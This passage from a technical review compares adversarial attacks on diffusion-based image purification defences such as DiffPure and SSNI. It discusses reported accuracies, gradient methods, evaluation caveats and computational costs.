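In DiffAttack, Kang and colleagues also added a term to the loss, because even an exact gradient can vanish or explode across thousands of layers. The term measures the distance between the noisy image at each level of the noising process and the partly denoised image at the same level. Increasing this distance disrupts the reconstruction, and part of the gradient reaches the input through far fewer layers.

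| Purifier and classifier | Budget | Earlier attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 70.6% | 46.9% |
| DDPM version, WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.0% | 54.7% |
| DiffPure, ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4/255 | 40.9% | 28.1% |

The earlier attack used BPDA for the DDPM version and adjoint gradients for the other two.

Lee and Kim's surrogate and DiffAttack reached almost the same figure for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, 46.8% and 46.9%. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.8% from PGD with exact gradients and many random draws, and similarly recomputes steps to save memory. The agreement suggests that most of the fall from 70.6% came from better gradients and little from DiffAttack's extra loss term. It is also some evidence that this family of attacks can't push the figure much below 46%, though all three follow gradients in much the same way and could share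 a weakness.

### Whether the perturbation goes away

Much of DiffPure's remaining robustness seems to come from randomness. Nie and colleagues tried a version that adds random noise at the start but denoises deterministically. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.8%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested diffusion purifiers against an attacker who knew the random values as well as the weights. It concludes that the purifiers mainly evade the attacker's chosen direction and have little ability to remove a perturbation. It proposes training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations to remedy this.

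This threat model is stricter than the usual white-box one, in which the random draws stay secret, so the result does not by itself show that DiffPure is broken. But it weakens the explanation that DiffPure works by returning images to the natural image manifold. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* gives further evidence against that explanation. Its maps of how purifiers respond to small changes suggest that purification rarely restores the clean input and more often smooths a perturbation into a consistent direction.

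If purification removes perturbations, it should also help a classifier that is already robust. Nie and colleagues reported that it did under AutoAttack, but Lee and Kim found that it lowered robustness when they used PGD and EOT. One adversarially trained network kept 69.0% accuracy under attack on its own, 58.2% behind a purifier with t* = 0.1, and 53.0% with t* = 0.2. The learned codec CRDR also made robust classifiers worse.

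### A defence built from many rounds

Lee and Kim's own defence adds and removes noise eight times, with little noise in the first rounds and the most in the last two. On CIFAR-10, the eight rounds take 470 denoising steps, and the defence averages the classifier's outputs over ten runs. Its accuracy under PGD with EOT is 55.8%, which is 9 points above DiffPure but 10 below a comparable adversarially trained network. On ImageNet at 4/255, its accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 39.1% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their comparison, but the attack there used only 20 steps of PGD.

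Räber and colleagues point out that Lee and Kim tested this defence with the attack that had beaten DiffPure rather than designing a new one for it. The defence's repeated purification is a particular reason for caution, because in Lee and Kim's experiments with simpler multi-round purifiers, the best attack on three rounds used a gradient through only two, and the best attack on five used a gradient through three. Fewer rounds also gave a better gradient for repeated JPEG, where the effect was far larger.

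Räber and colleagues tried two attacks of their own on ImageNet. The first was BPDA with a U-Net trained to imitate the purifier, a kind of stand-in that had worked against several codecs. On 100 images at 8/255, the attack did not lower accuracy, which was 68% on clean images and 69% on attacked ones. They suspect the U-Net could not capture the variation between runs. A network trained to minimise its average error on random outputs learns a compromise between the possible outputs, and the slope of that compromise may not resemble the slope of any actual run.

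They then raised the budget to 64/255, where the U-Net attack left 12% and random noise of the same size left 27%. They call these results comparable and conclude that the gradients carried no usable signal. But if both tests used about 100 images, a 15-point gap would rarely arise by chance, so the gradients probably carried a weak signal. Even so, the U-Net experiment took about 2,000 GPU hours and produced no useful attack at an ordinary budget.

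The second attack was PGD with EOT. To fit the full gradient into memory, Räber and colleagues weakened the defence by cutting it to nine denoising steps. They started with 64 images that the defended classifier classified correctly, used a budget of 8/255, and checked accuracy after each of 100 PGD steps. Over the second half of the attack, accuracy averaged 28.1%, with a low of 21.9%. Only nine of the 64 images (14.1%) were classified correctly at every step.

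The 28.1% is an estimate of how often one run of the defence classifies an attacked image correctly, while the 14.1% is closer to accuracy under repeated attempts. But the 14.1% also reflects mistakes the defence would make without an attack. If a purifier misclassified an unattacked image on 2% of runs, the chance of at least one mistake in a hundred runs would be 87%.

Räber and colleagues put overall accuracy at 19.9%, counting images that the system gets wrong without an attack as errors. They describe this as only slightly better than high-realism CRDR, but CRDR's accuracy had fallen to 8.9% after the same number of PGD steps. The purifier's advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because the test used only 64 images. The full defence may do better than the nine-step version.

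### What purification costs

DiffPure is slow because it makes many passes through a large network. Nie and colleagues measured 10.6 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image at t* = 0.1, compared with 0.055 seconds for the classifier alone, and ruled out real-time use. Lee and Kim's defence is slower still. Räber and colleagues compared it with CRDR on ImageNet, using one consumer graphics card.

| System | Time for 100 images | Total time relative to the classifier alone |
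|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 classifier alone | 0.5 seconds | 1 |
| CRDR | 1.5 seconds | 4 times |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | more than 60 minutes | more than 7,200 times |

The purifier kept 42.2% accuracy at 4/255, and CRDR kept 35.9%. Räber and colleagues call this comparable robustness, but both figures come from attacks that stopped before accuracy had levelled off. CRDR's accuracy nearly halved under the 400-step attack, and none of these studies ran an attack that long on the purifier at ImageNet scale.

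The computation burdens evaluators even more than defenders, because an attack needs thousands of gradients per image and each gradient requires a forward and backward pass through the defence. The 64-image test occupied two data-centre graphics cards for two days, or 16 images per card per day. At that rate, one card would need more than eight years to process the 50,000 validation images that Räber and colleagues used for codecs. Published figures for diffusion purifiers therefore tend to come from short attacks on a few hundred images.

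### Newer purifiers and the attacks they faced

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSNI, a method that adjusts the amount of noise added to each image. A network estimates the image's score, a vector that points in the direction in which the image's probability rises fastest. This vector tends to be longer for images further from ordinary ones, and in the paper's tests it grew with the perturbation budget. SSNI adds more noise to images with longer scores.

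The SSNI paper adds SSNI to existing purifiers and runs five attacks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It runs Diff-PGD, a variant of PGD, for only five iterations.

| Attack | DiffPure | DiffPure with SSNI | Lee and Kim | Lee and Kim with SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 93.3% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| BPDA with EOT | 81.9% | 82.1% | 88.4% | 87.3% |
| AutoAttack | 66.7% | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.3% |
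| Diff-PGD | 55.0% | 56.1% | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| DiffAttack | 47.2% | 48.2% | 56.0% | 56.8% |
| PGD with EOT | 48.0% | 48.6% | 56.1% | 56.5% |

SSNI clearly improves accuracy on clean images, where it avoids unnecessary noise. Under the two strongest attacks it raises accuracy by a point or less, which is too small a difference on 512 images to show better robustness. (Sun and colleagues cite a paper other than Kang and colleagues' for DiffAttack, so they may have used a different attack with the same name.) SSNI also gives attackers a new target, because a perturbation that reduced the score's magnitude would make the defence add less noise. An attack designed to do this would be a harder test than a standard one.

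Sun and colleagues' ImageNet results are another reason for caution about BPDA. GDMP's accuracy was about 76% under BPDA on CIFAR-10, but only 0.4% under PGD with EOT on ImageNet at 4/255. SSNI raised the ImageNet figure to 5.2%.

All these attacks limit the change to each pixel. DiffBreak, which Kassis and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead makes smooth, low-frequency changes and uses a measure of perceived similarity to keep the picture looking much the same. Such changes resemble the natural variation in photographs, so a denoiser is unlikely to remove them. *TARO* (2026) reports that the attack reduced the accuracy of both a version of DiffPure and a simpler one-step denoiser to 0% on CIFAR-10. This is not directly comparable with the 46% at 8/255, because the attacker is allowed to change individual pixels by more.

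*TARO* proposes a purifier that keeps substantially more accuracy against DiffBreak in a test with 20 random draws per step. The purifier also resisted images built to fool the DiffPure version, but that test is easier to pass because the attacker had not designed those images for the new defence.
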